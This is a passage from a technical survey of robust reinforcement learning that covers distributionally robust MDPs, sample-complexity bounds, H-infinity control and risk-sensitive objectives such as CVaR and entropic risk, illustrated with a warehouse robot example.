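Xu and Mannor describe $\mathcal M$ with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the sharp turn's true row is within an L1 distance of 0.2 of the nominal row with probability 0.9, and certainly within 0.6. The worst distribution puts probability 0.9 on the worst row of the inner set, worth 7.0, and 0.1 on the worst row of the outer set, worth 5.0, for an average of 6.8. A robust MDP that used only the outer set would value the turn at 5.0, and one that used only the inner set would ignore the 10% probability that the true row lies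 outside it.

For a single transition, the expected value depends only on the average row, here (0.58, 0.2, 0.22), so the designer can replace the two nested sets with one ordinary set of all possible average rows. Xu and Mannor prove that their full problem also reduces to a standard robust MDP, solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions.

Later methods can use more kinds of information. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, allow sets that are separate as well as nested, which suits a designer who expects either a dry floor or a wet one but nothing in between. In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, their policies did better than nominal policies, robust policies and those from Xu and Mannor's method. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) adds limits on statistical distances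 and on moments, such as means and variances. The problem stays tractable under mild conditions.

Many recent papers use "distributionally robust" in a second sense, to describe an ordinary robust MDP, because each row of the kernel is a distribution over next states. In those papers the adversary picks a kernel, and there is no distribution over kernels.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

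Theoretical work on learning robust policies usually treats the radius of the uncertainty set as given, chosen to protect against a real difference between the training and deployment environments. It studies how many samples are needed to estimate the centre of the set, the nominal kernel, well enough to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible worst-case return. Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the designer requests. All the samples come from the nominal kernel, not from the environment the agent will face.

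The table gives growth rates for rewards between 0 and 1, without constants and logarithmic factors. The radius is $\sigma$, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

| Problem | Access | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | Generative model | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ |
| Total variation | Generative model | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\sigma)\,\epsilon^2}$ |
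| Chi-square | Generative model | at most $\dfrac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ |
| KL, $\sigma\ge\log(1/p_{\min})$ | Generative model | $\dfrac{SA}{p_{\min}}$ |

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved the total variation and chi-square results using robust value iteration on the estimated kernel. For total variation, they also proved that no method can improve on their result by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Under total variation, learning a robust policy never takes more data than learning an ordinary one, and at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$ it takes about a tenth as much.

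Robustness reduces the data needed here because the adversary brings the states' values closer together. From any state it can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so the gap between the best and worst values is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. This is about 9 in this example, compared with up to 100 without an adversary. When values differ less, errors in the probabilities matter less. The benefit is limited to the amount of data, but the best worst-case return falls as $\sigma$ rises, and the cautious policies that large radii can produce are a separate drawback.

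For chi-square sets with a radius of about 1, by contrast, Shi and colleagues prove that learning takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as in an ordinary MDP, or 100 times as much at $\gamma=0.99$. These sets let the adversary multiply small probabilities, so with a radius of 1 it can raise the probability of a crash from 0.0001 to about 0.01. But if the crash never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the adversary can't raise it at all. A crash with a true probability of 0.0001 will be absent from a thousand samples 90% of the time, so the estimated worst case can be badly wrong even when the estimated probabilities are all very accurate.

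KL sets share this sensitivity to rare events. Wang, Bastian and colleagues show that KL robustness requires no extra data, up to logarithmic factors, if the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the first limit is 0.0001. For larger radii below 1, their upper bound on the data needed improves on the best earlier one by a factor of at least the smaller of $1/p_{\min}$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, up to constants. Their lower bounds show that a radius of about 1 can again require an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in data.

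Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can choose any transition with nonzero probability. The probabilities themselves no longer matter, so the learner only has to find out which transitions exist. This is why $\epsilon$ disappears from the last row of the table. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 100 samples per pair to see it, and further samples wouldn't change the policy.

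A generative model is a strong assumption, because a designer may have only a year of warehouse logs and no good simulator. Shi and colleagues extend their results to a fixed dataset that covers every state-action pair. The sample requirement then has $1/\mu_{\min}$ in place of $SA$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the least common pair's share of the data. With 400 pairs, the requirement is unchanged if all pairs are equally common, but it grows 25-fold if one pair accounts for only one sample in 10,000.

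The method in Jiao and Li's *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs only a single recorded trajectory, generated by one fixed policy. After every step, ordinary Q-learning moves its value for the current state-action pair towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But the recorded next state comes from the nominal kernel, and a robust update needs one from the worst kernel. If the recorded next state has a high enough value, the algorithm therefore sometimes relabels it as a low-value one. For the sharp turn with an L1 radius of 0.2, the worst row moves 0.1 of the clear aisle's 0.7 probability to a stall, so relabelling one clear aisle in seven as a stall gives the worst kernel's frequencies.

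The algorithm doesn't store the kernel, so with 100 states and four actions its memory grows with 400 pairs instead of 40,000 transition probabilities. In a revised version from October 2026, Jiao and Li prove that it estimates every robust value to within $\epsilon$ after about

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max(1-\gamma,\sigma)\,\epsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

steps, where $\mu_{\min}$ is now the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited pair and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the trajectory takes to forget where it started. The first term is larger than Shi and colleagues' bound for a fixed dataset by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Ordinary Q-learning can't avoid the same extra factor, and Jiao and Li expect that robust Q-learning can't either. The trajectory must also keep returning to every pair. No amount of logging helps with an action that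 the robot's operators never let it take.

These bounds are for discounted returns, and all except the one for very large KL radii grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They therefore don't directly cover a robot that should earn as much as possible per hour over years. Lu and colleagues study this average-reward problem with a generative model, for both sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. They solve discounted problems with $\gamma$ close to 1, and the number of samples needed to learn a good policy grows at most as

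$$\frac{SA\,H^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ measures how much the starting state affects the total reward in the long run. Estimating the best worst-case average reward, without finding a policy that achieves it, takes fewer samples by a factor of $p_{\min}$.

For KL sets, Lu and colleagues assume that the agent can travel between the states that matter under the nominal kernel, and that the radius is too small for the adversary to remove any transition. Otherwise the adversary might trap the agent in one part of the warehouse, and the best average reward would depend on where the agent started. Total variation and Wasserstein sets need neither assumption, because the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one whenever the radius is positive.

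The factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ reaches 10,000 when the rarest transition has a probability of 0.01. It may partly reflect the method of proof. Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 bound for total variation sets that doesn't contain $p_{\min}$, although it requires a stronger assumption about how the states connect.

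## H-infinity control and its influence on robust reinforcement learning

Control engineers also work with inaccurate models, usually of machines whose state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed. In H-infinity control, they treat the model's error as an unknown disturbance to the machine and look for the controller that limits the effect of the worst disturbance. This is a worst-case objective, but it limits the adversary differently from an uncertainty set of transition kernels.

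### Optimal on average, barely stable

H-infinity control grew out of a failure of the average-case objective. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes a linear system, random noise with known statistics, noisy sensors, and a cost that grows with the square of the state and of the control. The LQG controller estimates the state from the measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. No controller has a lower average cost under the nominal model.

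When the controller sees the state exactly, the continuous-time version of this design has a guaranteed safety margin. For example, the system stays stable even if the machine responds only half as strongly to the controls as the model predicts. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margin is guaranteed when the sensors are noisy.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, and define $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the real machine responds $m$ times as strongly as the model predicts, the system is unstable whenever

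$$m>1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

At $q=\sigma=60$, both $d$ and $f$ are 10, so a machine that responds just over 1% too strongly is unstable. At $q=\sigma=9{,}996$, an error of about 0.01% makes it unstable. Engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

Reinforcement learning can find the same fragile controllers. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used a discrete-time version of Doyle's example in which the optimal controller fails if the machine responds 0.07% too strongly. They searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, using exact gradients rather than simulation estimates. The best policy had a cost about 8% above the optimum and failed at an error of 1.1%. Adding random perturbations to the control input during training produced policies that tolerated larger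 errors but performed somewhat worse.

### The largest amplification

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected that average-case design requires the statistics of the disturbance, when engineers often know only a set it belongs to. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance may occupy a narrow frequency band anywhere in the audible range. Zames proposed minimizing the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. For a stable linear system, this factor is the peak of its frequency response, called the H-infinity norm.

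Zames favored the worst case because bounds on the largest amplification can be multiplied, not because a worst case always describes uncertainty more faithfully than an average. If one component amplifies by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the chain amplifies by at most 6. This rule fails for averages. Suppose two filters each amplify the same 1% of frequencies tenfold and block the rest. The root-mean-square amplification is 1 for each filter but 10 for the pair.

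Zames showed that feedback cannot reduce the unweighted peak of a system's sensitivity to disturbances below 1, because no physical controller reacts instantly. The H-infinity criterion is therefore useful only if the designer chooses weights that emphasize some frequencies over others.

### A robot on a centre line

Suppose the warehouse robot should follow the centre line of an aisle. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the line, $u_t$ its steering correction and $w_t$ a push from the uneven floor:

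$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=x_t^2+u_t^2.$$

The robot sees $x_t$ and steers by $u_t=-kx_t$, so $x_{t+1}=(1-k)x_t+w_t$. If the pushes are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance $v$ of $x$ satisfies $v=(1-k)^2v+1$, and the average cost per step is

$$(1+k^2)\,v=\frac{1+k^2}{k(2-k)}.$$

This is lowest where $k^2+k-1=0$, at a gain of $k\approx 0.618$, with an average cost of about 1.618.

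For the worst case, consider a steady push of 1. The robot settles where steering cancels the push, at $u=-1$ and $x=1/k$, and pays $1+1/k^2$ per step. No other disturbance does more damage per unit of energy, meaning per unit of $\sum w_t^2$, if $k$ is between 0 and 1. To see why, write $\|x\|$ for the square root of $\sum x_t^2$, starting from $x_0=0$. The equation of motion gives $\|x\|\le(1-k)\|x\|+\|w\|$, so $\|x\|\le\|w\|/k$. The largest amplification, the square root of total cost divided by total energy, is therefore

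$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k^2}}.$$

The amplification is 1.90 at $k=0.618$ and $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$ at $k=1$. When $k$ is above 1, the robot oversteers, the worst push is one that alternates in direction, and the amplification rises again. The H-infinity controller therefore uses $k=1$.

With a gain of 1, $x_{t+1}=w_t$, so the cost is exactly 2 per unit of disturbance energy for every disturbance, and the average cost is also 2. With the average-optimal gain of 0.618, the cost per step is only 0.72 under alternating disturbances but 3.62 under steady ones. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 1 increases the average cost by 24% and reduces the worst-case cost by 45%.

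Lower amplification also protects against model error, by the small-gain theorem. If the error acts like a push at most $c$ times the combined size of $x$ and $u$, and the system amplifies pushes by at most $\beta$, then each trip around the feedback loop multiplies a disturbance by at most $c\beta$. The system is therefore stable if $c<1/\beta$. The limit $1/\beta$ is 0.53 for the average-optimal gain and 0.71 for the H-infinity gain.

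For example, suppose the aisle slopes away from the line and the steering is 30% weaker than the designer thought, so that $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+0.7u_t+w_t$. The error is $0.5x_t-0.3u_t$, which gives $c=\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2}\approx0.58$. The distance from the line grows by about 7% per step with a gain of 0.618 and shrinks by 20% per step with a gain of 1.

### A disturbance that costs energy

The same problem can be written as a game. The designer minimizes and an adversary maximizes

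$$\sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2-\beta^2w_t^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the attenuation level. (Control papers usually write $\gamma$, which here is the discount factor.) If the designer can hold this sum to zero or less from $x_0=0$, the total cost is at most $\beta^2$ times the energy of the disturbance, whatever the disturbance is.

For the robot, suppose the value of the game from state $x$ is $Px^2$. Then

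$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\left[x^2+u^2-\beta^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\right].$$

If $P$ exceeds $\beta^2$, a larger push always gains the adversary more than it costs, and the game has no finite value. If $P<\beta^2$, the worst push is $w=P(x+u)/(\beta^2-P)$. Substituting this and minimizing over $u$ gives

$$P(P-1)=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2-1},\qquad k=P-1.$$

When $\beta$ is infinite, the penalty rules out any push, and $P=1.618$ gives the average-optimal gain. As $\beta$ falls, $P$ rises until it equals $\beta^2$ at $\beta^2=2$. No controller, even one with memory, can guarantee a level below $\sqrt2$.

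| $\beta$ | Gain | Average cost | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| $\sqrt2$ (limit) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

A designer need not go all the way to the limit. Setting $\beta=2$ removes about half of the excess amplification and raises the average cost by only 3%. (Minimizing the expected exponential of the cost leads to the same equations.)

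### Morimoto and Doya's algorithm

Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this game into reinforcement learning. They replace the cost with an arbitrary reward $r$, add a discount for distant rewards, and credit the agent for withstanding a disturbance:

$$\text{augmented reward}=r(x,u)+\beta^2w^2.$$

The agent maximizes this and the adversary, which they call the disturber, minimizes it. Their "actor-disturber-critic" has three learned parts:

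1. The actor chooses the control $u$ and the disturber chooses the push $w$, each with some random noise for exploration.
2. The critic predicts the discounted sum of augmented rewards. Its error at each moment shows whether things went better or worse than expected.
3. The actor moves towards noise that preceded a better result than expected, and the disturber towards noise that preceded a worse one.

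If a given or learned model describes how $u$ and $w$ affect the state, the actor and disturber don't need separate training. When the control cost is quadratic, formulas give the best control and the worst disturbance from the gradient of the critic's value function. This disturbance pushes the system towards states with lower value, with a strength proportional to $1/\beta^2$.

Morimoto and Doya first tested the method on a simulated pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and theory gives the exact answer. Training started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. The critic converged to the theoretical value function, and the separately trained actor and disturber nearly reached the theoretical gains. They then trained a robust agent and a standard agent, both with learned input models, to swing a 1 kg pendulum up from below. The robust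 agent could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with 30 times the friction, while the standard agent failed. On the original pendulum, the standard agent needed fewer swings than the robust one.

In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied $\beta$ and measured the heaviest pendulum each agent could swing up and balance after training on a 1 kg pendulum.

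| $\beta$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest pendulum (kg) | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

The theory predicts this steady trend. A harder task, making a simulated three-link robot stand up, gave a less favourable result. With the friction used in training, the standard method succeeded in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. With six times the friction at the hip, the standard method fell to 11 and the robust one stayed at 17. The robust method therefore has the better worst case, but if both levels of friction are equally likely, the standard method has the better average, 19 against 17. Its maximum regret is also smaller if these are the only two policies available, because it is at most 6 successes behind, while the robust method is up to 10 behind. With 100 trials per condition, the standard method's fall is clear,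 but the gaps between the two methods could be partly due to chance.

Later work used a neural network as the disturber. It started from the same idea, that modelling errors act like extra forces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* credits this idea to control methods.

### An energy penalty or a set of kernels

In a rectangular robust MDP, the adversary has a hard limit in each state and can't use what is left over in another state. The H-infinity game sets no such limit, but penalizes the adversary for the energy of its disturbances. This penalty makes sense only if errors have a size, so it suits a gust of wind or a heavier load better than a small chance of entering the wrong aisle, which a transition kernel describes directly.

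A designer who chooses a set of kernels knows before solving the problem which environments the worst-case return covers. With a penalty, those environments are harder to identify in advance. At $\beta=2$, the worst push on the robot is $w=0.19x$, so the adversary imitates an aisle with $x_{t+1}=1.19x_t+u_t$. At $\beta=1.5$, it imitates one with $x_{t+1}=1.41x_t+u_t$. The small-gain theorem does specify a set in advance, which contains every stable error, fixed or time-varying, with a gain below $1/\beta$. But it guarantees only stability within that set, not a particular cost.

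Jongeneel, Summers and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Robust Linear Quadratic Regulator*, construct a set of linear models for which the game gives the exact worst-case cost. The set limits the expected discounted energy of the model error, so an error counts for more in states that the system visits often or that lie far from zero. The set therefore depends on the controller. Making the adversary harsher never shrinks the set, but the designer learns its size only after solving the game, and the method can't produce every size.

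### Which guarantees survive learning

For a linear system with a known model, the designer can solve the game exactly. With nonlinear dynamics, the worst-case value function must satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which Morimoto notes has no general analytical solution. A learned critic only approximates the solution, so the chosen $\beta$ is no longer a proven limit on amplification. The policy worked on the 3 kg pendulum, but that test doesn't show that it would work on every pendulum within some distance of the model.

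Discounting weakens the stability guarantee even for linear systems. Jongeneel and colleagues use a weaker notion of stability for discounted costs, under which the state may grow by any factor below $1/\sqrt\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma=0.9$, a robot's distance from its intended path could grow by 5% at every step and the discounted cost would still be finite.

The learning process can fail too. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that updating the controller and the adversary by simple gradient steps may not work even in linear games with quadratic costs. A double-loop algorithm, which finds the adversary's best response before each change to the controller, restores the convergence and stability guarantees. For linear systems with unknown dynamics, Sun and Jia (2024) prove in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem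 with unknown dynamics* that their learning method gets close to the solution of the game if the error in each iteration is small enough.

For nonlinear systems, *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a policy together with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that should shrink over time. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the agent recovered from impulses four to six times as strong as its own maximum force, while the other methods almost always failed. This is good evidence of robustness to impulses, but the theory applies only if the learned function meets the theory's conditions in every state, including those not visited in training.

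If the designer estimates the model from data, the guarantee holds only with some probability. In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Matni contrasts the probabilistic guarantees of machine learning with the worst-case guarantees of robust control. A controller designed for a confidence set of models combines the two, as does a robust MDP with a confidence set of transition kernels.

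The benefit of designing for the worst case also depends on how the designer estimates the model. Jongeneel and colleagues show that the worst-case model almost always has larger coefficients than the estimated one, as in the robot example, where the coefficient was 1.19 instead of 1. Larger coefficients help when the estimates are too small, as they tend to be under regularized least squares, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. They argue that when the estimates are unbiased, the adversary is more likely to move the model away from the truth than towards it.

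## Risk-sensitive objectives and robustness to a wrong model

A robust MDP protects against errors in the model of the environment, whereas a risk measure penalizes bad outcomes that occur by chance even when the model is correct. For many risk measures, the policy that is optimal under the measure is also optimal for some robust MDP. One method can therefore handle both problems, but only if the reweighted probabilities used by the risk measure include the model's actual errors.

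### Entropic risk and CVaR

Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, credit Howard and Matheson with bringing risk into MDPs, by optimizing an expected exponential of the total reward or cost. Converting the result back into units of reward gives the entropic risk of a random return $X$:

$$\text{ERM}_\lambda(X)=-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right].$$

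The exponential gives low returns more weight, especially when $\lambda$ is large. Entropic risk approaches the mean return as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and the lowest possible return as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. It equals the mean return at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the lowest possible return as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

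Suppose a delivery earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 9. The worst 20% of runs are half failures and half successes, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 5. The entropic risk is 8.41 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 4.49 at $\lambda=0.5$.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning it meets four conditions. Raising some outcomes never lowers the score, adding a constant to every outcome adds it to the score, and doubling every outcome doubles the score. The average of two random returns scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. Entropic risk fails only the doubling condition. At $\lambda=0.1$, a delivery worth 10 scores 8.41, while one worth 20 scores 15.06, which is less than twice as much.

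### The same scores from an adversary

Every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expectation over some set $\mathcal Q$ of probability distributions:

$$\rho(X)=\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_q[X].$$

For CVaR, $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. At $\alpha=0.2$ the limit is five times, so the adversary can raise the probability of a failed delivery from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the mean to 5. This equals the mean of the worst 20%, because the adversary lowers the mean most by giving the worst outcomes as much probability as the limit allows.

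Entropic risk replaces the limit with a penalty based on KL divergence:

$$\text{ERM}_\lambda(X)=\min_q\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\frac1\lambda\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$, the adversary raises the probability of failure to 0.232. The mean falls to 7.68, the penalty adds 0.73, and the total is 8.41 again.

### From one outcome to a robust MDP

Four steps extend this result to sequential decisions:

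1. After a given state and action, the next state is a random outcome whose probabilities form one row of the kernel. The CVaR of its value is therefore the lowest expected value over all rows that multiply each nominal probability by at most $1/\alpha$.
2. Applying CVaR at every step, to the value of everything that follows, turns the Bellman update into a robust one with an sa-rectangular set. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves that the risk-sensitive and robust problems then have the same optimal action in every state. The proof also covers weighted averages of CVaR at different levels.
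3. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk replaces the set with a KL penalty at each step. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove a general version, in which each risk measure of a broad class has a matching penalty on the adversary. An ordinary robust MDP is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it.
4. If the noise is a normally distributed push with variance 1, moving its mean by $w$ has a KL divergence of $w^2/2$. The penalty is then proportional to the energy of the push, as in the H-infinity game.

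For the robot on the centre line, minimizing the expected value of $e^{\theta\times\text{total cost}}$ gives exactly the H-infinity gain for $\beta^2=1/(2\theta)$. For example, $\theta=1/8$ gives the same controller as $\beta=2$. The limit $\beta=\sqrt2$ corresponds to $\theta=1/4$, and for any larger $\theta$ the expected exponential cost of a long enough run is infinite for every controller.

Earlier definitions counted the randomness in the agent's own actions as part of the risk, which made the adversary's set depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues instead take an ordinary average over the agent's actions and apply the risk measure only to the next state, so the penalty is the same for every policy.

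The equivalence also helps with learning. With a KL penalty, an algorithm needs only the average of $e^{-\beta V(s')}$ over next states $s'$ under the nominal kernel, where $\beta$ now denotes the degree of risk aversion. It can estimate this average from recorded transitions, without searching for the worst kernel. But strong risk aversion may require far more data. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples contains the factor $(e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}/\beta)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies this factor by about 650,000. They don't know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable or a result of their proof.

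### Risk at every step or over the whole run

Applying a risk measure at every step (nested risk) can give a very different answer from applying it once to the total return (static risk). Suppose the robot makes ten independent deliveries like the one above, with a mean total return of 90. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 5 for each delivery, so the nested score is 50. The static score is the mean total return in the worst 20% of ten-delivery runs, which is 75.8.

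The nested adversary can raise the probability of failure fivefold every time. The probability that all ten deliveries fail then grows by a factor of $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. With static CVaR, the probability of each complete run can grow at most fivefold. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, express this as a budget that the adversary must spread over the run:

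$$\prod_t\frac{P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\ \le\ \frac1\alpha.$$

Grand-Clément notes that the altered probabilities may have to depend on the whole history $h_t$, as written here. The budget also links different states, so the set is not rectangular.

Static CVaR is less cautious than nested CVaR, but it protects less against a wrong model as the number of deliveries grows. If the true failure rate is $f$, ten deliveries earn $100(1-f)$ on average, so the static score of 75.8 is a valid lower bound on the true mean for failure rates up to 24%. Over a hundred deliveries, the static score is a valid bound only up to about 14%, because luck averages out over a long run but an error in the model affects every delivery. The nested score is a valid bound for failure rates up to 50%, for any number of deliveries.

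Nested CVaR has its own fault, because its score depends on when the agent receives information. Suppose the robot has a single delivery to make and passes a checkpoint on the way. Half the time the route ahead is clear and the delivery always succeeds. Otherwise the route is crowded and the delivery fails with probability 0.2. The overall probability of failure is still 0.1, so static CVaR is still 5. But a nested adversary can first make the crowded route certain and then make failure certain, so the score falls to 0. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic risk and its limits, the mean and the worst outcome, avoid this dependence.

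Without discounting, entropic risk gives the same score whether the designer applies it at every step or to the total. With discounting, the two scores agree only if $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step. Zhang and colleagues keep $\lambda$ constant, so their objective differs from the entropic risk of the discounted return.

### Why some CVaR programs are wrong

The best policy for static CVaR may depend on what the agent has already earned. A robot that has had a good day can afford a gamble that would push a bad day into the worst 20%. One exact method uses another formula for CVaR:

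$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_z\left\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(z-X,0)\right]\right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below $z$. This is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the total reward so far. The drawback is that this total can take a huge number of values.

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid this by tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They claimed that their dynamic program finds the best policy, and many later algorithms relied on this claim. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes it with a one-step example at $\alpha=0.5$. The agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In state 2 it earns 10. In state 1 it can play safe and earn 0, or gamble and either earn 100 with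 probability 0.6 or lose 50 with probability 0.4.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of its outcomes are 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the −50s, with probability 0.2, and some of the 10s, with probability 0.3, so CVaR is −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4.

The error comes from letting the agent choose its action after the adversary has fixed the new probabilities. To limit a cautious agent to 0, the adversary must put all the probability on state 1, but in the program the agent would then gamble, for a mean of 40. The adversary therefore gives state 1 a probability of only 0.6, at which both actions yield 4. A real agent must commit to a policy before the adversary chooses, and no policy guarantees 4.

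Chow and colleagues' link between CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds, because it concerns a fixed policy. Methods that track the accumulated reward are also unaffected. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the program's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal from every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

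### A fair coin and a blocked aisle

Suppose the robot can choose between a job that always earns 4.9 and a job that earns 10 or 0 on the toss of a coin. The designer has tested the coin often enough to be practically certain it is fair. An uncertainty set built from this evidence contains only one transition kernel, so the robust MDP selects the coin toss because its mean is 5. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ selects the job that always earns 4.9, because the worst 20% of tosses all earn 0.

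By duality, CVaR gives the same choice as a robust MDP whose adversary can make the coin always land badly. The set of models available to this adversary reflects the designer's dislike of bad luck, not a belief that the coin could be biased. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls neutrality towards luck natural when the policy will run many times and the results average out. The coin toss is therefore the better choice for a robot that repeats the job all year.

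Now suppose that nothing is random but the designer doesn't know the layout. The left aisle earns 10 if it is open and 0 if a shelf blocks it, and the right aisle always earns 8. In the nominal model the left aisle is open and earns 10 on every run, so its CVaR is 10 at every level and its entropic risk is 10 for every $\lambda$. Reweighting outcomes can't change this, because the blocked layout has zero probability in the nominal model. The robot therefore goes left however risk-averse the designer is, whereas a robust MDP that includes both layouts sends it right.

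Shao and colleagues prove that when the designer applies a coherent risk measure at every step, a small enough error in the model's parameters changes the optimal value only slightly. The result assumes that the costs, transition probabilities and available actions vary continuously with the state, the action and the parameters. It does not cover large errors, such as changing the probability of a blocked aisle from 0 to 1.

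### Risk over models

A designer with a prior over contexts can apply the risk measure to the choice of model. Sharma and colleagues first average over luck within each model and then apply a coherent risk measure to the resulting expected returns:

$$\max_\pi\ \rho_{c\sim p}\left(V(\pi,c)\right).$$

They argue that the error lies in the belief about which model is true. Only one model is true, so almost any spread of probabilities over the models is wrong. They assume that the designer understands the randomness within each model well.

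CVaR over the three warehouse floors gives these scores:

| $\alpha$ | Fast | Careful | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8.0** | 6.35 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | **3.75** | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

At $\alpha=0.2$, the worst case for Careful is a damp floor with probability 0.75 and ice with probability 0.25. Careful is the best of the three for $\alpha$ between 0.0625 and 0.45, Timid is best below that range, and Fast is best above it. By lowering $\alpha$, the designer can move gradually from the average case to the worst case. EPOpt applies a related idea to deep networks by training on the worst-scoring fraction of simulated runs.

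Sharma and colleagues' policies can also learn during a run, for example about how a particular patient responds to treatment. In their algorithm, a linear program repeatedly finds the most damaging reweighting of the prior, while a tree search improves the agent's policy against that reweighting. The linear program requires a finite list of models.

Risk over models doesn't account for luck within a model, so it doesn't avoid the coin toss. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* proposes applying CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which covers both because the return varies with the run and the model. The table shows the choices at $\alpha=0.2$ if the designer believes that the left aisle is blocked with probability 0.1.

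| Objective | Coin toss or certain job | Left or right aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Coin toss | Left |
| CVaR within the nominal model | Certain job | Left |
| Worst case over models | Coin toss | Right |
| CVaR over models | Coin toss | Right |
| CVaR over luck and models together | Certain job | Right |

The combined objective is harder to optimize reliably. Hau and colleagues say their counterexample refutes the optimality of its Bayes-adaptive algorithm, among others. Both objectives that use a prior also depend on which models the prior includes. If the designer gives a blocked aisle a probability of zero, the robot goes left.

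## Worst-case training with deep networks

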